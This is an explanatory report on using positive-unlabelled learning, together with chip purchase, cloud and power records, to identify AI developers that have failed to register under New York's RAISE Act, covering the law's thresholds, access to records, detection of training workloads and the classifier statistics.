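# Finding unregistered AI developers from compute purchases and cloud records with positive-unlabelled learning

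## Who has to register, and who might be missing

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that develop the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, and New York State now requires some of them to register. The register depends on companies coming forward. The regulator will have a short list of developers that have filed, and could perhaps obtain a much longer list of organisations that buy large amounts of computing power, either as chips or as time on a cloud provider's machines. Nobody can supply a list of the developers that should have filed but did not. If those developers are on the longer list at all, they are mixed in with banks, film studios, weather services and other heavy users of computing that have never trained a large AI model.

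Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning is a branch of machine learning for cases where an analyst knows some members of a group and has to look for the rest in a mix of members and non-members. Whether a regulator could use it to find missing developers depends first on who the law requires to register, because that determines who counts as missing.

### Training compute and the thresholds

The laws pick out developers mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with decimals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models, considers training compute a useful proxy for what a model can do. Legislators can also write it into law as a number. The current thresholds are 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in New York and California.

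An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 H100s running for a little over three months. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour (an assumed price), the total is roughly $140 million. Reaching the European threshold takes a tenth as much chip time and money. An organisation can hardly spend sums this large without leaving invoices and usage logs, which is the main reason to think purchase records are worth searching.

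### New York's register

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The statute requires "large frontier developers" to register, and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) sets out what that term means. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and that users can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much computing power.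 A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Under these definitions, an unfinished training run can count, so an organisation may have to register before its records show anything close to 10^26 operations, and invoices do not show what it intends to do next. The developer must also itself have used, or intend to use, the computing power, so a company that makes small adjustments to someone else's very large model does not seem to qualify, even though the model it sells is a frontier model.

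A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The contents of that statement, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), are mostly about identity:

- the developer's name and every other name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
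- if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the preceding five years (for a publicly traded company, only owners of 50% or more);
- three points of contact.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported facts change materially. The state must publish the list of filers without their contact details.

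The registration form provides only part of what is needed to train a classifier. The business names and owners help match a registered developer to the accounts under which it buys chips and cloud time, which may be in a subsidiary's name. But the statute does not require the developer to report how much computing power it used, where, or from whom it bought it. The responsible office may add to what the form requires, so it could presumably ask for this information. Unless it does, the regulator has to obtain registered developers' purchase records separately, as it would for everyone else.

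That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, the department announced, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). So at the start of December 2026 no developer is yet in breach, and the list a classifier would learn from is still incomplete. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, has also announced her own enforcement unit and begun hiring for it.

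The penalty for not registering is smaller than the law's largest fines, though press coverage has tended to confuse the two. DIGIT may impose $1,000 a day for failing to file, after notice and a hearing, plus whatever the developer would have owed towards the office's running costs. A full year without filing would therefore cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company above the $500 million line, plus the unpaid share. The penalty clause is also somewhat unclear, and a lawyer for an unregistered developer would no doubt point out that it refers to a "large frontier model", a term that the definitions do not contain.

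The attorney general can seek larger penalties in a civil action, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) ties these penalties to failures such as not reporting a safety incident or not transmitting a required document. A disclosure statement may well count as a required document, but this is arguable and no court has ruled on it. When reporters asked what the state would do about companies that fail to register, a spokesperson declined to give specifics, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

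### Duties elsewhere, and few lists

California and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). These laws resemble New York's in most respects other than the register. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. But SB 53 has no registration step, so California learns who its frontier developers are through what they publish and report. Which companies the law covers is also not fully settled. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the choices California makes as it implements the law. Illinois's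 SB 315, which starts in 2027, adds independent audits to similar duties, and Chip Dispatch mentions no register there.

The European Union comes closer to having a list, but of models rather than companies. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and to pose systemic risk, so its provider must assess and mitigate risks and report incidents. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, and requires the Commission to publish a list of these models.

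The United States has no federal register of AI developers and no federal duty to register. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reported in November that no public law of the current Congress sets general rules for private AI systems. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, would have helped a search for unregistered developers. It required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from cloud providers that hosted very large clusters, defined as those capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with fast networking between the machines. A developer that didn't report might therefore still have appeared in its provider's report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

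The remaining rules rely on the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the European act, the American order and the voluntary British approach, and found that none had set up an independent technical way to check whether developers had disclosed the relevant training runs. New York's register does not add one either. Each developer files a statement about itself, and the statute provides no second source to compare with the list of those who filed.

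### Three reasons to be absent

A company that trains very large models and is missing from New York's list may be exempt, may be late or mistaken, or may be evading the law. Only companies in the last two groups properly count as unregistered developers, and records of computing purchases often won't show the difference.

The revenue threshold exempts a young company that has raised a lot of money but sold little. By the estimate above, a 10^26 run might cost about $140 million in rented chips, which investors can supply to a firm with no revenue. The New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026) also exempts the Empire AI research consortium, and accredited universities in the state when they are doing academic research. Government bodies are exempt because they fall outside the definition of a "person", and a company that keeps its models out of New York has no obligations under the law.

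Some developers stay under the compute threshold and still produce models that worry people. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek would have fallen below California's 10^26 threshold, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A search for unregistered developers looks for those that the law requires to register and that haven't, so a regulator that wants to find dangerous models would have to define its target differently.

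A frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not have to register, but it must still report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, as EconoTimes points out. This entitles DIGIT to incident reports from companies that do not have to tell it they exist. Finding an exempt developer might therefore be useful, even though it would not expose a violation.

Given how the thresholds work, a developer could easily fail to register by honest mistake. It may finish a training run below 10^26 operations and then cross the line months later through reinforcement learning, with no single purchase to show when that happened. Its engineers may count operations differently from the regulator. A subsidiary may forget that the law adds its affiliates' revenue to its own. The revenue test also uses the preceding calendar year, so a company that grew past $500 million during 2026 becomes a large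 developer on the day the law takes effect, quite possibly before its accountants have finished the 2026 accounts. A letter would probably be enough to get developers like these to register.

Evasion is harder to assess, since there is no record of it yet. Companies have clear reasons to avoid registering, because registration makes their names public, obliges them to tell the state who owns them, and makes them pay a share of DIGIT's costs. The state divides those costs among the large developers, so each one that doesn't register raises the others' bills, which may make registered companies a good source of tips. But most of the best-known laboratories could not plausibly hide, and a firm that regulators already know about is certain to be penalised if it fails to register. A deliberate evader is more likely to be a company that few people think of as an AI developer, or one that buys its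 computing through others.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes some of the ways a developer can go unregistered. It can spread training across reporting boundaries, so that no one provider or jurisdiction sees the whole. It can also fine-tune an existing model, or use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one and needs less computing of its own. New York's law defines a person to include groups "acting in concert", so firms do not escape it merely by dividing a training run among themselves. But the records may not show that the firms are sharing a run unless somebody links their accounts. Distillation can bring a developer's own computing below the threshold, so that it legally avoids the duty to register.

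Invoices and cloud logs can at best show that an organisation probably used a lot of computing for training. They do not show its revenue, its plans or whether anyone in New York uses its models. A regulator would have to establish those facts from other sources before treating the organisation's absence from the register as a violation.

### How many developers there are to learn from

The number of registered developers will be very small. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that in April 2025 there were 2 publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026. One company often trains several models, so there are fewer developers than models, and the revenue threshold reduces the number further. 張 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta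 as companies that the New York thresholds cover.

A reasonable guess is that New York's first list will have roughly four to twelve names. The projection may have been too low, and it leaves out models that developers never announced. But even with two or three times the projected number of models, the list would be short and give a classifier very few examples to learn from. With ten examples, a single company with unusual buying habits would make up a tenth of the classifier's known developers. The companies on the list are also unlikely to be typical of those missing from it.

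The register should grow over time, which would help somewhat. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 81), and between 103 and 306 above 10^25 (median 165). How much the register grows depends on whether the additional models come from new companies or the same few. The threshold may also change. Epoch AI warns that any rule based on training compute will either cover a large number of models or need its threshold raised over time, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology has to report every year on whether the state's definitions need updating. Each change of threshold would also change which organisations the classifier should identify.

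A regulator could enlarge the set by adding the developers on the European list, since more models pass 10^25 than 10^26. But the classifier would then learn to recognise organisations that may have used a tenth of the computing power set as the threshold in New York's law, and it would flag some companies that have no duty to register there.

### The idea of positive-unlabelled learning

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both developers and non-developers, but the regulator has confirmed examples only of developers. Labelling every organisation outside the register a non-developer would mislabel the missing developers and teach the classifier to pass over the organisations it is supposed to find. PU learning instead treats the registered developers as known positives and everyone else as unlabelled, a group of many non-developers and a few developers in unknown proportion. The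 classifier learns what distinguishes the registered developers' records from those of the unlabelled group, then scores each unlabelled organisation on how closely it resembles the registered developers. Suppose that ten companies meet the legal test, eight register, and the records also cover 5,000 unregistered organisations. The two missing developers make up 0.04% of the unlabelled group, and ideally their scores would place them near the top, where an investigator would look first.

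No government or research group appears to have published a system that uses positive-unlabelled (PU) learning to find unregistered AI developers. The case for one has to rest on the statistics of PU learning, research on how governments might monitor computing power, and other fields where investigators have searched for missing members of a group in much the same way.

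## What purchase and cloud records reveal

To score organisations by their resemblance to registered developers, a regulator needs a table with one row for each entity and columns describing how it buys and uses computing power. An entity is one organisation, with its accounts, subsidiaries and resellers linked together. Nobody has such a table, so a regulator would have to assemble it from the records of chip makers, server builders, exporters and cloud providers. These companies keep records mostly for billing, and each knows about only its own part of the trade.

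### Who holds which records

An AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia, the largest maker, sells mainly to server builders and big cloud companies. Its sales ledger would typically list the buyer, chip model, quantity, date and delivery address for each sale. In principle, chip makers' ledgers give the fullest count of chips, but when the buyer is a server builder, they don't show who will eventually use the chips.

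The server builder knows its customer, or at least the next reseller in the chain. Its record of a sale would show the number of machines, the number of chips in each (often eight), where the machines went, and what networking equipment the customer ordered with them. The networking order is useful evidence because a customer that wants to run thousands of chips as a single system has to buy very fast links between the machines, while a film studio rendering separate frames mostly doesn't.

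If the machines leave the country, the exporter has to record what they are, who will receive them and where. An application for an export licence also includes the intended use. A sale from an American server builder to an American data centre leaves no export record, which is a serious gap when applying New York's law.

Cloud providers hold the richest records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists what they already collect for billing, fraud detection and running their services: the hardware configuration, the type of chip, the chip-hours consumed, the network layout between chips, power draw and network traffic. A row might show that one account held 8,000 H100s in a single fast-networked cluster from 1 March to 29 May, used 17.3 million chip-hours, and paid from a particular bank account. But each provider's records cover only its own customers and exclude machines those customers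 own, and nobody combines the records across providers.

Some well-known developers would be hard to describe from any of these sources. Google designs its own AI chips and trains on them in its own data centres, so neither Nvidia's sales records nor another company's cloud invoices would show much of its training. Google DeepMind will probably be on New York's short register, so the classifier would learn from a partly blank row. The state's registration office, DIGIT, could ask Google for the missing data, but it can't ask developers it hasn't found. If only registered developers supplied these data, the classifier would mostly learn to recognise which developers DIGIT had asked.

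### A 10^26 training run in chip-hours and dollars

The New York threshold can be converted into chip-hours and chip counts, which appear on invoices. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours at the rate assumed earlier (40% of the chip's peak, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second). Finishing it in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips running continuously.

The cost of the run depends on which rental price is used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported two measures for mid-October. An index of actual transactions at specialist AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, which puts the run at about $190 million. The median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53, which puts it at about $245 million. The earlier estimate of $140 million assumed $2 an hour and now looks low. A customer renting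 32,000 chips would negotiate its own price.

Dollars are also a poor measure of computing when customers rent different chips. Nvidia's newer B200 performs roughly 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so the same run needs about 30 million chip-hours. A B200 rented for $9.52 an hour at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the run would cost about $290 million. Before comparing customers, a regulator should convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance, and record spending in a separate column.

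Even then, chip-hours give only a range for the number of operations, which is what the law counts. A developer that achieves 30% of peak performance gets 7.5 × 10^25 operations from 69 million H100-hours, and one that achieves 50% gets 1.25 × 10^26. Their invoices would be identical, but only the second developer exceeds New York's threshold. The invoice also covers failed runs, small experiments and answering users' questions (inference), not all of which counts towards the training of one model. Records like these can identify customers in the right range, but they can't establish whether a borderline customer is over the threshold.

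### From accounts to entities

A hypothetical company with $600 million in revenue trains a model over 90 days on 32,500 H100s. It rents 20,000 from one cloud provider in its own name, 8,000 from a second provider through a research subsidiary, and 4,500 through a reseller. It may not be trying to hide anything, since a single provider might not have that many chips free. At the rate above, the chips in the three accounts perform about 6.2 × 10^25, 2.5 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Each figure is below the 10^26 threshold, but the total is just above it. Unless someone connects the accounts, they appear in the records as three large customers that are each under the threshold.

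Linking records would start with identifiers that unrelated customers rarely share. A 2024 proposal for customer checks by cloud providers, discussed below, listed most of the useful ones: the customer's name and address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses used to access or administer the account. Two accounts paid for from the same bank account or administered by the same office are probably related. Such a match might connect the company to its subsidiary even if their names have nothing in common.

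Ownership records provide a second route. For registered developers, these are in the disclosure statement. For everyone else, the regulator would depend on company registers, annual reports and whatever information the providers have collected from their customers. The reseller's account is harder still, because the cloud provider's invoice names the reseller. Someone would have to obtain the reseller's customer list and divide the 4,500 chips among those customers.

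Errors in attributing compute can make a company look too small or too large. If the regulator misses the subsidiary, the example company's total drops from 1.01 × 10^26 operations to about 7.6 × 10^25 and seems to be under the threshold. A reseller whose compute hasn't been divided among its customers can look like a single customer with the chip count and spending of a frontier developer. A careless matching rule based on ownership would also merge two competing laboratories into one entity if the same investment fund held 5% of each.

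Once the accounts are linked, the features are mostly simple arithmetic. For the example company, at $2.74 an hour, the row might look like this:

| Feature | How to calculate it | Example company |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | Purchases by all linked companies, in H100-equivalents | None on record |
| Chip-hours rented | Chips multiplied by hours, over all linked accounts | 70 million |
| Peak simultaneous chips | Largest number in use at the same time | 32,500 |
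| Length of reservation | Time for which the largest blocks were held | 90 days |
| Networking | Share of chips in clusters with fast links between machines | 86%; unknown for the reseller's chips |
| Spending against revenue | Yearly computing bill divided by yearly revenue | 32% |
| Ownership | Ultimate parent, its country and its major owners | One parent, privately held |

The peak number of chips in use at once can distinguish customers with similar total chip-hours. A company that runs 8,000 H100s all year to serve a chatbot also accumulates 70 million chip-hours, but it never uses more than 8,000 chips at once. The length of a reservation also helps, since a training run ends while a popular service is meant to keep running.

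The ratio of computing spending to revenue needs more careful handling. Spending $190 million on computing might be a minor expense for a bank, but for a company with $600 million in revenue it suggests that computing is close to the whole business. However, the highest ratios will often belong to the young, well-funded companies that New York's revenue threshold exempts, so a classifier that gives the ratio too much weight would send investigators to exempt companies.

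### Who may see the records

Each company can look at its own records, but a regulator's access is much more limited. DIGIT can question the developers that register with it, but the organisations it would be searching for have not registered. The federal Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that sell computing services to the public from giving customer records to a government agency without legal process or the customer's consent. An agency can use an administrative subpoena to obtain names, addresses, payment details and the length and type of service. More detailed logs generally require a court order or a warrant. DIGIT would need the power to subpoena cloud providers, and it is far from clear that one subpoena could cover all of a provider's large customers.

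In early 2024 the US Commerce Department tried to create a fuller record by proposing know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a provider verifies who a customer is and who owns it. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, American cloud providers would have had to run a written programme for identifying foreign customers and establishing whether an account's owners were US persons. Their foreign resellers would have had to do the same, and the American provider would have been answerable for them. Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that they knew could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

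This proposal would have supplied much of the information needed for entity linking, but mainly for foreign customers. An American company renting 32,000 chips from an American provider would not have appeared in the training reports. The proposal never became binding, and as of spring 2026, cloud providers had no obligation to verify their customers or share customer information with the government, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes President Biden's 2023 order as imposing identity checks on American providers, but the order, which has since been revoked, left the details to a Commerce rule that never got past a draft.

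The same commentary gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips remotely through Amazon Web Services. This became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Amazon presumably had an account record for whoever was paying, but no one outside the company had reason to look at it.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of American chips as it controls their shipment. The House passed it in January 2026, and a companion bill was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The bill concerns access by foreign persons and leaves Commerce to decide which items, countries and uses to restrict. It doesn't itself require customer checks,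 but providers could hardly comply without knowing who their customers were.

Commerce has meanwhile acted under its existing powers. In November 2026 its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced a rule to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). (Federal documents now use "super intelligence" where they used to say AI.) The rule, which took effect on 19 November, applies to the chips because export law generally covers the movement of goods and not their rental. Anyone exporting or transferring the chips abroad needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to certain customers.

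Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. TPP, the measure export rules use for chips, is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the training rate used above, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than those New York wants to register.

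The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer over several buildings. It is less clear how the sites will be added up in practice, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on this before the deadline of 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving these customers above the threshold have until mid-February, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence.

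The rule covers only customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This makes it much less useful for finding unregistered developers. A data centre in Malaysia now has to investigate whether a customer has Chinese owners, but if it concludes that the customer is, say, Canadian, the rule doesn't require it to report how many chips the customer uses. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt even when the customer is Chinese.

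One part of the rule could produce records about American developers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence, and companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt only if the government receives certain reports. The Bureau should therefore learn which American companies are receiving chips in those five countries. A state agency would need the Bureau's agreement to see the reports, which would not cover data centres in Texas or Virginia.

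No single body holds all the records needed to train the classifier, and none has clear authority to combine them. Nvidia knows where it shipped its chips, each cloud provider has records of its own customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security has records of some exports, and DIGIT will know who has registered. To get any training data, a regulator would need new legislation or voluntary agreements with many companies. It would also face privacy objections from customers who have done nothing wrong.

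### Telling training from other heavy computing

Purchase records show how much computing an entity could have done. A regulator needs usage records to learn what the entity did with the chips. Weather forecasting, drug discovery, film rendering and inference can all occupy thousands of chips. Training differs because the chips work on the same model at once and must exchange results after each step before starting the next. This produces heavy traffic between machines and a regular pattern in the power they draw.

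*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers trained on an MIT dataset from an academic computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using power use, network traffic and chip utilisation. Jobs on such clusters are tiny by frontier standards, though, and the people running them had no reason to disguise them.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a method for commercial clouds that relies mainly on data that providers already collect. It compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it to be training. Other jobs are "potentially training" if they exceed one or two thresholds and "non-training" if they exceed none.

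The suggested threshold for total operations is 10^24, a hundredth of New York's, because a developer might have split a large run into smaller jobs. The method then adds up the operations in each customer's possible training jobs, including those that ran one after another and those that ran side by side while exchanging data. It marks the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach it within three or four years. For a three-year limit, that speed requires about 2,600 H100s at the rate used above.

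Seferis and Fist argue for this design by reasoning through cases and do not run it on any data, so nobody knows its error rates. Their main argument is that a customer can add decoy activity to a training job but can't remove the computation, speed and bandwidth the job needs. This is a fairly good reason to expect few missed runs, except, as they acknowledge, with training methods that need almost no communication between sites. It does not prevent false alarms. They accept extra inspections for the sake of caution and reason that few companies can afford frontier training. But 10^24 operations cost only about $1.9 million at October's rental price, which many companies can afford, and a business using 3,000 H100s to answer customers' questions would exceed the speed threshold without training anything.

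The method also assumes that much of the work in the previous two parts is already done. It assumes the customer's identity is known, so it can add up jobs across accounts only if somebody has linked them. It also relies on providers reporting large jobs to one another or to a central body, a practice Seferis and Fist describe as only partially implemented. For PU learning, their three measurements are probably more useful as columns in the table than as a way to classify each job directly, because the classifier could then learn from registered developers how much weight to give each one.

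Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, measured chips directly. Once a second, they sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of these readings reveals the customer's data or code. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Nearly half the training runs were designed to look like something else.

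The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It found 98.9% of the training work (recall), and 97.4% of the work it labelled as training was labelled correctly (precision). It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises when they were new to the classifier.

These are strong results, but the precision depends on the mix of work in the experiment, where about three in five runs were training. If only one job in a hundred were training, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 25%. The experiment also used machines with at most eight chips and counted all training, including that of small image classifiers. A bank training its own fraud detector would be correctly labelled as training, even though it is of no interest to DIGIT. The readings become useful when a regulator combines them with chip-hours to estimate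 how much of an entity's computing went into training. They also have to be trustworthy, but a company that owns its machines controls the software that reports them.

A power meter outside the company's control would avoid that problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured the false-positive rate of detecting training from power alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) have since done so in simulation, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They looked for the rhythm of training in a whole data centre's power draw, which rises while the chips compute and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. Because the rhythm drifts as machines overheat or slow down, they used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking a faint signal whose frequency changes.

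The evaluation used simulated five-minute recordings, 200 with a large training run and 200 with inference instead, all against a background of smaller jobs. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the method detected at least 96% of the training runs at every tested level of drift in their rhythm. A simpler method that looked for a fixed frequency did nearly as well when the rhythm was steady, detecting 98%, but detected only 23% when the drift was moderate.

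At a 1% false-alarm rate, a data centre with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a day's recordings into one decision. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. They also tried eight ways of disguising a run, and most had very little effect. The most effective escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, and in a small experiment it required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

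All the recordings came from a mathematical model of a data centre. The researchers built the inference part themselves and had not checked it against real measurements. The method also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself. Processing a large batch of documents through a finished model can produce a similar rhythm, and so can a chip's power-management circuits. Real false-alarm rates could well be higher than the simulated ones.

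The method needs at least two electricity readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Utilities usually record consumption over many minutes, so a regulator couldn't get these readings from electricity bills. Each reading also covers a whole building, so in a shared data centre someone would still have to work out which tenant was responsible. If a company trains in its own data centre, a meter that takes these readings may be the only source of usage data the company doesn't control, but the regulator would first have to install it.

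## How the method scores entities by resemblance to registered developers

Suppose a regulator has nevertheless managed to build the table. In this invented example, the records cover 10,000 entities, 12 of which are developers that the law requires to register. Eight have registered and form the labelled set. The other four are in the unlabelled set, along with 9,988 entities that are not developers. A real regulator wouldn't know that there were four, but assuming this makes the method easier to explain.

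The simplest approach is to train an ordinary classifier to tell the eight registered developers from the other 9,992 entities. Elkan and Noto (2008) showed in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that, under one strong assumption, the resulting scores are wrong only by a constant factor, even though the training counts every unregistered entity as a non-developer.

### From the chance of being registered to the chance of being a developer

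The classifier gives each entity a score g(x), where x stands for everything in the entity's row. The score estimates the probability that an entity with those features has registered, but the regulator wants the probability that the entity is a developer.

The "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption connects the two. Under SCAR, every developer has the same chance of appearing in the labelled set, whatever its features. A developer that rents 100,000 chips would be no more likely to register than one that rents 30,000. The chance of being labelled is called the label frequency, c, and is 8/12, or 2/3, in the example.

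Only developers register, so an entity has registered only if it is a developer and has also filed:

P(registered | x) = P(developer | x) × P(registered | developer, x)

Under SCAR the last term equals c for every x, and g(x) is an estimate of the left-hand side. Therefore:

g(x) = c · P(developer | x), or P(developer | x) = g(x) / c

Dividing every score by c doesn't change their order, so a regulator that only wants to know whom to look at first can rank entities by g without estimating c. Because the probability g/c can't exceed 1, g should never exceed c. Even an entity whose records leave no doubt that it is a developer should score only 2/3, because a third of such entities haven't registered.

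For an entity outside the register, g/c is too high, because it leaves out the fact that the entity hasn't filed. To correct for this, divide the chance that the entity is a developer and hasn't filed by the chance that it hasn't filed:

P(developer | x, not registered) = (1 − c) · (g/c) / (1 − g) = ((1 − c)/c) · g/(1 − g)

When c = 2/3, an unlabelled entity with g = 0.4 has a first factor of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 and a second factor of 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667. Multiplying them gives a probability of about 0.333, or one in three, that the entity is a developer.

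Counting gives the same answer. If ten entities have identical records and each scores 0.4, on average four of them have registered. Those four are two-thirds of the developers in the group, so the group has six developers. The other two developers are among the six entities that haven't registered.

| Score g | Chance of being a developer, ignoring the register | Chance if the entity has not registered |
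|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 (the average) | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 5.6% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.667 (the ceiling) | 100% | 100% |

These probabilities depend heavily on c, although the ranking does not. If only half of all developers had registered, the entity scoring 0.4 would have a 67% chance of being a developer, and if 80% had, the chance would be 17%. Estimating c is difficult. SCAR is also doubtful for this register, since a famous laboratory is surely more likely to file than a company trying to avoid notice.

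The scores must also be well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the entities scoring 0.4 have registered. According to Elkan and Noto, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, is usually close to calibrated. They say decision trees and support vector machines (SVMs, which look for a boundary between two groups) generally aren't, and need a further correction. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, warn that dividing by c works only with well-calibrated models and so is not always robust. A regulator with eight registered developers could hardly check the calibration, so it should trust the order of the scores more than the percentages.

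Elkan and Noto tested the method on a search for proteins that belonged in a specialised database. They had 2,453 known members and 4,906 unlabelled proteins, 348 of which earlier manual work had identified as members. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.947 for a classifier trained with all the true labels and 0.931 for the method of dividing by c.

They did better, at 0.942, when they entered each unlabelled protein in the training data twice, once as a member and once as a non-member, and weighted the two copies using the formula for unlabelled cases. With this method, an entity scoring 0.4 would be entered as a developer with a weight of one-third and as a non-developer with a weight of two-thirds.

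These results are close to the ideal. But Elkan and Noto had about 300 times as many labelled cases as the regulator in the example, and 7% of their unlabelled proteins were members, whereas only 0.04% of the regulator's unlabelled entities are unregistered developers.

### Picking out likely non-developers first

Other methods, called two-step methods, first look for unlabelled cases that are very unlike the positives, then train an ordinary classifier on the positives and these "reliable negatives". Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, recommend two-step methods when positives and negatives are clearly separate, because they then tolerate departures from SCAR better than methods that rely on it. Two-step methods have trouble drawing the boundary when the groups are close together.

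In one popular version, the regulator would move, say, two of its eight registered developers into the unlabelled set as "spies", train a classifier, and treat any entity that scored below both spies as a non-developer. Bekker and Davis note that this needs enough labelled examples for the spies to be reliable. With only two spies, one odd company could set the cut-off. If Google were a spy, its partly blank row might make it score below thousands of banks and film studios, leaving the regulator with hardly any reliable negatives.

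The regulator can find them more easily by first screening companies on compute use, because the law is based on operation counts. A company that rented 50 H100s for a whole year used less than 1% of the chip-hours in a training run of 10^26 operations. If the regulator has linked the company's accounts correctly, it can set the company aside without machine learning. Suppose this screen leaves 300 heavy users, including all 12 developers. Developers then make up 4% of the table instead of 0.12%, which is much easier to work with.

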